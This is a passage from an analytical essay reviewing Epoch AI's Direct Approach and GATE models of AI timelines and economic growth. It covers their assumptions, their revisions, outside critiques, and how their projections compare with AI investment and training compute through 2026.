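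The paper describes this process as turning labour into something the economy can accumulate, like capital. This is confusing because the economy accumulates chips and algorithms, while a digital worker is a program that someone can switch off at any time. Erdil and colleagues call the description a metaphor and expect other formulations to give similar predictions. The wording does not bias the results, because their equations already represent chips and algorithms separately.

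### How the planner decides

The planner chooses spending to maximise

the sum over all years of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person in year t, β is a discount rate of 5%, g is population growth of 0.25%, and η is 1.45. With this η, an extra dollar matters only 37% as much to someone who already consumes twice as much. This limits how much consumption the planner gives up today for the sake of much richer people later.

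No formula gives the best plan, so a computer searches for one. The simulation moves in one-year steps, each with five independent choices: four divide output among its five uses, and one divides compute between training and running. To simulate 80 years without the cut-off at the end distorting the results, the program optimizes over 160 years, which means choosing 800 numbers. It starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises welfare, a method called gradient descent.

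A search like this can stop at a plan that no small change improves, even though a very different plan would be better. The program therefore checks whether a much simpler plan does better, and whether a slightly different measure of welfare leads to a better solution. These checks can reveal some failures but may miss others. The paper's appendix still contains a drafting note about explaining what, if anything, is done to avoid this problem. Epoch AI warns users about optimisation errors and suggests that, when a result looks odd, they change a parameter slightly to see whether the result changes a lot.

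In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member writes that GATE has more than 40 parameters and a "clunky" solver with numerical stability problems. They had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the interactive version of GATE, and many of the replica's predictions differed greatly from the original's.

### Omissions that make the transition too fast

GATE doesn't model robots and assumes that AI without a body can fully replace a person at any task, including physical ones. This makes automation too easy, as Epoch AI acknowledged in its announcement of *GATE*. Users can allow for this by capping the share of tasks that AI can ever do. If the last 20% always needed people, for example, output could still rise about 14-fold with capital fixed, so the lack of robots weakens the case for very rapid growth but doesn't remove it.

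Leaving out the supply of training data, which is scarcest for physical tasks, has the same effect. Erdil and colleagues say that moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. Full automation in GATE takes a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP. Even with software at its maximum efficiency, that run would need 10³⁰ physical FLOP, which is within that range.

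GATE also assumes a fixed list of tasks, so people never take up new ones that AI cannot yet do, though people have often done so after earlier waves of automation. This makes full automation arrive too early in the model. The effect on output is less clear, because new tasks would also create value.

Two of GATE's default settings make growth faster. Workers move instantly to tasks that haven't been automated, though the user can instead assume that they never move. Land and natural resources don't limit production unless the user includes them.

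The planner is probably the largest source of optimism in GATE. It is a decision-maker who knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, and who counts every benefit of research, including those a company could not capture. Real investors are less certain and care mainly about their own returns. Epoch AI offers optional add-ons for both problems. But the standard model has no companies, prices, taxes or subsidies, and these could raise or lower investment. A tax on chips would slow the transition, while a subsidy, or a race between companies to dominate the market, could lead to more investment than the planner would choose. A planner who also counted the dangers of advanced AI might invest less.

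### Omissions that make it too slow

Outside computing, technology in GATE never improves. AI raises output by supplying more labour, but it doesn't discover better drugs, materials or ways of organising a factory. Erdil and colleagues recognise that this may make their growth estimates too conservative. They left such discoveries out partly because, for many parameter values, the model would then predict growth so fast that consumption has no upper limit, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle.

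Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who spent about three hours reviewing GATE for Epoch AI, considered some of its assumptions fatal because they effectively ignore superhuman performance. This criticism seems largely right. GATE counts a faster AI system only as more digital workers, which undervalues speed where one step must wait for another. In the model, training has no further value once AI can do every task that people do, so the planner stops it. Epoch AI replies that GATE is about the period leading up to full automation and is likely to predict poorly near that point and beyond it. That limit is fair, but AI could be far better than people at some tasks, including research, long before it can do all of them.

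Greenblatt also asked whether AI could change how quickly companies build chip factories. In GATE it cannot, because the penalty for fast expansion stays the same throughout. Users can weaken this penalty. At the lowest settings Epoch AI suggests, buying 100% of the existing stock costs 2.3 times the ordinary price instead of ten times. But the weaker penalty applies from 2025, before any AI system could have caused it.

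The same problem affects research on AI itself. Some researchers expect a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress speeds up without new chips. GATE does not include this feedback directly. Automation makes the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research, but AI's improving research ability does not increase what each dollar of research buys.

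The low value of λ makes this omission more important. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for human researchers working on a chess program, then multiplied it by 0.35 to get 0.14, because some extra funding raises prices instead of buying more research. That reduction would be less justified for digital researchers, since developers can copy them. If research effort rose 100-fold, software efficiency would grow 1.9 times as fast with a λ of 0.14, but 6.3 times as fast with 0.4. Users can raise λ, though again only for the whole simulation.

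Greenblatt also pointed out that GATE sets aside no compute for research experiments, which he thought used more compute at the time than either training or running models for useful work. Including experiments would work against such an acceleration by leaving less compute for automation. It would also slow software-only progress, because a million digital researchers would still have to share the available chips to test their ideas.

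## What did the models predict, and how do the predictions compare with events?

The last published version of the Direct Approach gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI. In GATE's default simulation, the world invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 and its economy grows by 23% in 2027. The Direct Approach extends past trends to find when they cross a threshold, while GATE calculates what a very well-informed planner would do. By December 2026, most of the trends behind the Direct Approach had continued, but investment in AI was at most a few percent of what GATE's planner would have chosen.

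### How the Direct Approach sets a date

Each random draw dates transformative AI to the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain > training requirement

Epoch AI's 80% interval for the ceiling on spending is 0.0137% to 1.46% of gross world product, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at 2023 levels. FLOP per dollar depends on a top chip's speed, price and working life. The working life is three years if chips improve by 30% a year and 12 years if they stop improving.

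Epoch AI bases its estimate of algorithmic progress on the rate in computer vision, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplies this rate by a factor for how well it carries over to potentially transformative models (median about 0.66) and caps the total gain (median about 160,000-fold).

The model gives a 57% probability of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. A tenth of the draws cross the threshold by 2025, half by 2029 and 90% by 2084. The tail is long because effective compute grows slowly once spending can grow only as fast as the world economy and algorithms are near their limit. A draw with a very high compute requirement may then take decades to reach it or never do so.

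The predicted date is also sensitive to the inputs Epoch AI had to guess. Convergence Analysis varied these inputs when the median was 2033. Assuming a judge only two to five times slower than the ideal one moved the median to 2076, and raising the required k-performance tenfold moved it to 2057. Changes in the opposite direction never moved it earlier than 2025, because the model already accounts for the failure of 10²⁵ FLOP runs to produce transformative AI.

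### Why the median moved from 2036 to 2029

The first reported median was 2036. A run shown in Epoch AI's published code, *timelines-direct-approach*, has that median and gives a 29% probability of transformative AI by 2030. *When Might AI Outsmart Us* (Henshall, 2024) reported a median of 2033 in January 2024, as did Convergence Analysis that May. The final version of the page gives a median of 2029. Epoch AI's revision log lists the changes but not their effects on the median, so the last column below is an inference.

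| Date | Change | Likely effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Lowers the training requirement, because imitation gives only an upper bound | Several years earlier |
| 31 July 2023 | Bases algorithmic progress on computer vision instead of a staff poll | Later |
| 23 August 2023 | Fixes a bug that gave a few draws an extremely low requirement | Slightly later |
| 20 October 2023 | Raises yearly spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246% | Several years earlier |
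| 20 October 2023 | Raises algorithmic progress slightly | Slightly earlier |
| 9 January 2024 | Stops scaling the graphs as if arrival by 2100 were certain | Probably none |
| 5 March 2024 | Switches off the interactive controls | None |

A calculation with central values gives roughly the same sequence of dates, assuming chips improve by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Before July 2023, the requirement was about 10³⁵ FLOP and effective compute grew by about 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, which gives 2035. The July changes reduced the requirement to about 10³² FLOP and the growth to about 0.7, which gives 2032. The October changes raised the growth to almost 1.0, which gives 2030. So the July revision probably accounts for the move to 2033 and the October revision for the move to 2029. But both reports of 2033 appeared after October, so they may have relied on older output.

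In the new spending range, "146%" means an increase of 146%, or 2.46 times the previous year's spending. The range comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which found that costs across 124 systems grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of 0.37 to 0.56. That interval is equivalent to growth of 2.3 to 3.6 times a year, and the slightly narrower 80% interval fits 2.46 to 3.46. The same analysis found that costs for large-scale systems alone grew much more slowly, by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The October revision therefore replaced the trend for the largest runs with the trend for all significant ones.

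The appendix to the final page still lists the old spending range and the poll-based range for algorithms. Anyone who rebuilds the model from the appendix will probably get a median two or three years too late.

Besiroglu told Henshall that Epoch AI's researchers tended to expect slower progress than the model suggested.

### What happened when other forecasters supplied the inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 forecasters, including experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to the Direct Approach, so Hadshar and the institute put the forecasters' answers into the 2023 version of the model.

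| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth accounted for more of the difference in dates than any other input, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The forecasters submitted their last answers in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. One team wrote that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years.

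This input has been too low so far. The superforecasters' median cost for a run in 2024 was $35 million, which would rise to only about $530 million by 2050 at 11% a year. Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $61 million. If that cost grew 2.4 times a year, the lower of two measured growth rates discussed below, the largest run would have cost more than $800 million by 2026. The forecasters could still be right that growth will eventually stop, but spending would have to level off much higher than they expected.

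In the last row of the table, the model uses the superforecasters' inputs and gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.75%. Part of this gap comes from a difference in definitions. The tournament's definition required a year in which world output rises more than 15% above its previous peak, which would require wide adoption. But the gap is so large that most superforecasters probably also rejected something in the model's structure, such as the idea that a fixed amount of compute is enough.

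### Training runs and algorithms up to 2026

The revised inputs have been much more accurate than the ones they replaced. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. The Direct Approach's final range of about 2.5 to 3.5 covers most of the gap between these two estimates, while its earlier range of 1.3 to 1.9 was below both.

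Chips have also improved about as fast as the model assumed. According to Epoch AI, their performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. Multiplying this by the growth in cost gives about 5.2-fold growth in training compute a year, close to the 5-fold that Epoch AI measures for leading language models since 2020.

Developers publish little about individual training runs, but the trend gives a rough idea of their size. Growing 5-fold a year from 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, the largest run would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. Enough hardware exists for this. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At full speed, these could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in four months, though real training runs are slower.

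If algorithms have also doubled in efficiency each year since 2023, effective compute reached roughly 10^28.4 FLOP in 2026. The model's central requirement is nearly four orders of magnitude higher, at about 10^32 FLOP. At the current pace, developers would reach it around 2030, so events have almost exactly matched the Direct Approach's central projection.

This supports the model's projections of spending and hardware, but it is little evidence for the training requirement, because the model puts most of its probability on training runs larger than any so far. The absence of transformative AI does rule out some of the lowest requirements, and the median would move somewhat later if Epoch AI updated on larger runs as it once did on runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the model gave only a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, so its failure to arrive by then does not show that the model was wrong.

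Whether transformative AI has arrived is hard to judge. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. These tasks are a narrow sample, but a system that could replace researchers in general should be able to do them.

Algorithmic progress is the least certain of the measured inputs. After applying the transfer factor, the Direct Approach assumes that efficiency roughly doubles each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025) argues that the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls much faster, by a factor of 60 a year. The estimate leaves out many proprietary models because their training compute is unknown, and some of its steepest results rest on very few models.

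If a 60-fold yearly gain also applied to new capabilities, effective compute would have passed 10³² by 2026. Since transformative AI does not seem to have arrived, either matching existing capabilities is much easier than reaching new ones, or the central estimate of the compute required is too low, or both. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but this doesn't settle the question because prices also reflect cheaper chips and cheaper ways of running models.

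### GATE's default path and its brakes

In GATE, growth rises sharply long before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, defined as more than 30% a year, requires AI that can do about 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected complementary tasks to limit output more than this, but found that even much stronger bottlenecks usually didn't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years of the simulation.

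They also thought the default 23% for 2027 was extremely unlikely to be right. To see whether missing frictions explained the figure, Epoch AI built three optional add-ons. One assumes that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it. Another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate. Potlogea and Ho tested it with a 50% chance that automation would never go beyond 30% of tasks. The last assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks, which strengthens the bottlenecks.

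With all three switched on, the modelled economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their 20th-century peaks. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that large accelerations happen more easily than they had thought, and they find it hard to understand why some sceptics are so confident. They contrast their view with that of economists such as Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years.

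Their own claim is quite modest. As examples of overconfidence, they give a probability below 1% or above 99% that growth above 30% is possible this century. Many sceptics would fall between those limits. The XPT superforecasters, for instance, gave a 2.75% chance of growth above 15% by 2100 when asked directly.

The add-ons show that the result survives some realistic frictions, but none of them tests GATE's assumption that enough compute is sufficient for automation.

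### $25 trillion against actual spending

GATE's early growth depends on enormous investment. With default settings, its planner puts 24% of world output, or $25 trillion, into AI in 2025. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* gave 20%, or nearly $20 trillion. Potlogea and Ho explain that the world pays workers around $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all that work, even a huge sum would be worth spending to bring full automation forward.

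Actual spending was far lower. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). By October 2026, they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, based on figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026). These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out other companies and countries. Still, GATE's planner would have spent about 60 times the four companies' 2025 total.

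Adding the research spillovers alone barely changes the predicted initial investment. Adding investor uncertainty as well reduces it from 24% of world output to about 15%, or some $16 trillion, which is still 40 times what the four companies spent.

Potlogea and Ho suggest several other reasons, such as fear of future regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' reluctance to bet on something unprecedented. They admit they cannot identify the main one, and that investors may see flaws in GATE that its builders missed. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, which they say should be weighed against the harm AI might do.

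That inference seems weak. GATE's investment path is a recommendation for an imaginary planner, so lower actual spending does not refute it the way it would refute a forecast. But the recommended spending is 40 times the actual amount even after two corrections for how real investors behave. It is at least as likely that the model overstates the payoff as that investors worldwide are spending too little. Rapid growth in AI spending does not settle the question, because it shows that developers and their backers expect large returns, but not that they expect those returns to come from automating all work. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's estimate.

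GATE's figure of 23% growth in 2027 also depends on the planner's investments. In GATE, AI can do 30% of tasks after a training run of about 10^29.4 effective FLOP. If training compute kept growing 5-fold a year and software efficiency 1.7-fold, as GATE assumes at first, developers would reach that level around 2028 or 2029. Accepting GATE's link between compute and automation is therefore no reason to expect 23% growth in 2027, because the real world did not make the investments that produce it. World growth has recently averaged about 3% a year.

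### What economists made of the growth forecast

In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Benzell reasoned that even if AI able to do any non-physical task appeared at once, perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new equipment. For growth to exceed 20%, companies would have to automate practically all of that quarter within two years. He thought robots and reinvested profits would come too late to help. Fradkin added that companies often spend years reorganising around a new technology before their output rises.

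This objection is about how quickly businesses can use AI, so it would hold even if AI improved as fast as GATE assumes. It gained some support in October 2026, when Epoch AI wrote that the computing capacity being built could run more AI agents than the US has workers. GATE would count much of that capacity as additional labour, but an agent adds to output only if someone has found useful work for it.

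Benzell and Fradkin also tried GATE's interactive version. Benzell entered the highest training requirement it allowed and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He argued that a model should allow for a future without a takeoff, even if its builders consider a takeoff likely. This seems a sound reply to the claim that GATE's results are robust, since users can vary the parameters only within ranges that all lead to rapid growth. Fradkin said nobody has a clue about the FLOP gap fraction. When he reduced it from 0.55 to 0.4, the surge in growth moved noticeably, from 2027 to 2028.

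They saw more value in GATE as a way for technologists and economists to talk to each other, because it states assumptions that both groups can examine. Fradkin noted that many people at Epoch AI expected a takeoff closer to 30 years, though Benzell replied that Besiroglu was not one of them.

Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation that the institute knows of, but says that realistic predictions would require calibrating it with real-world data and adjusting its equations and parameters. Epoch AI has also used simple extrapolation to look further ahead. In *AI in 2040*, its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, extend the trends that Epoch AI measures, starting by asking whether training compute will keep growing 5-fold a year. Sevilla introduced the exercise as more speculative than any similar one they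 had dared to do before.
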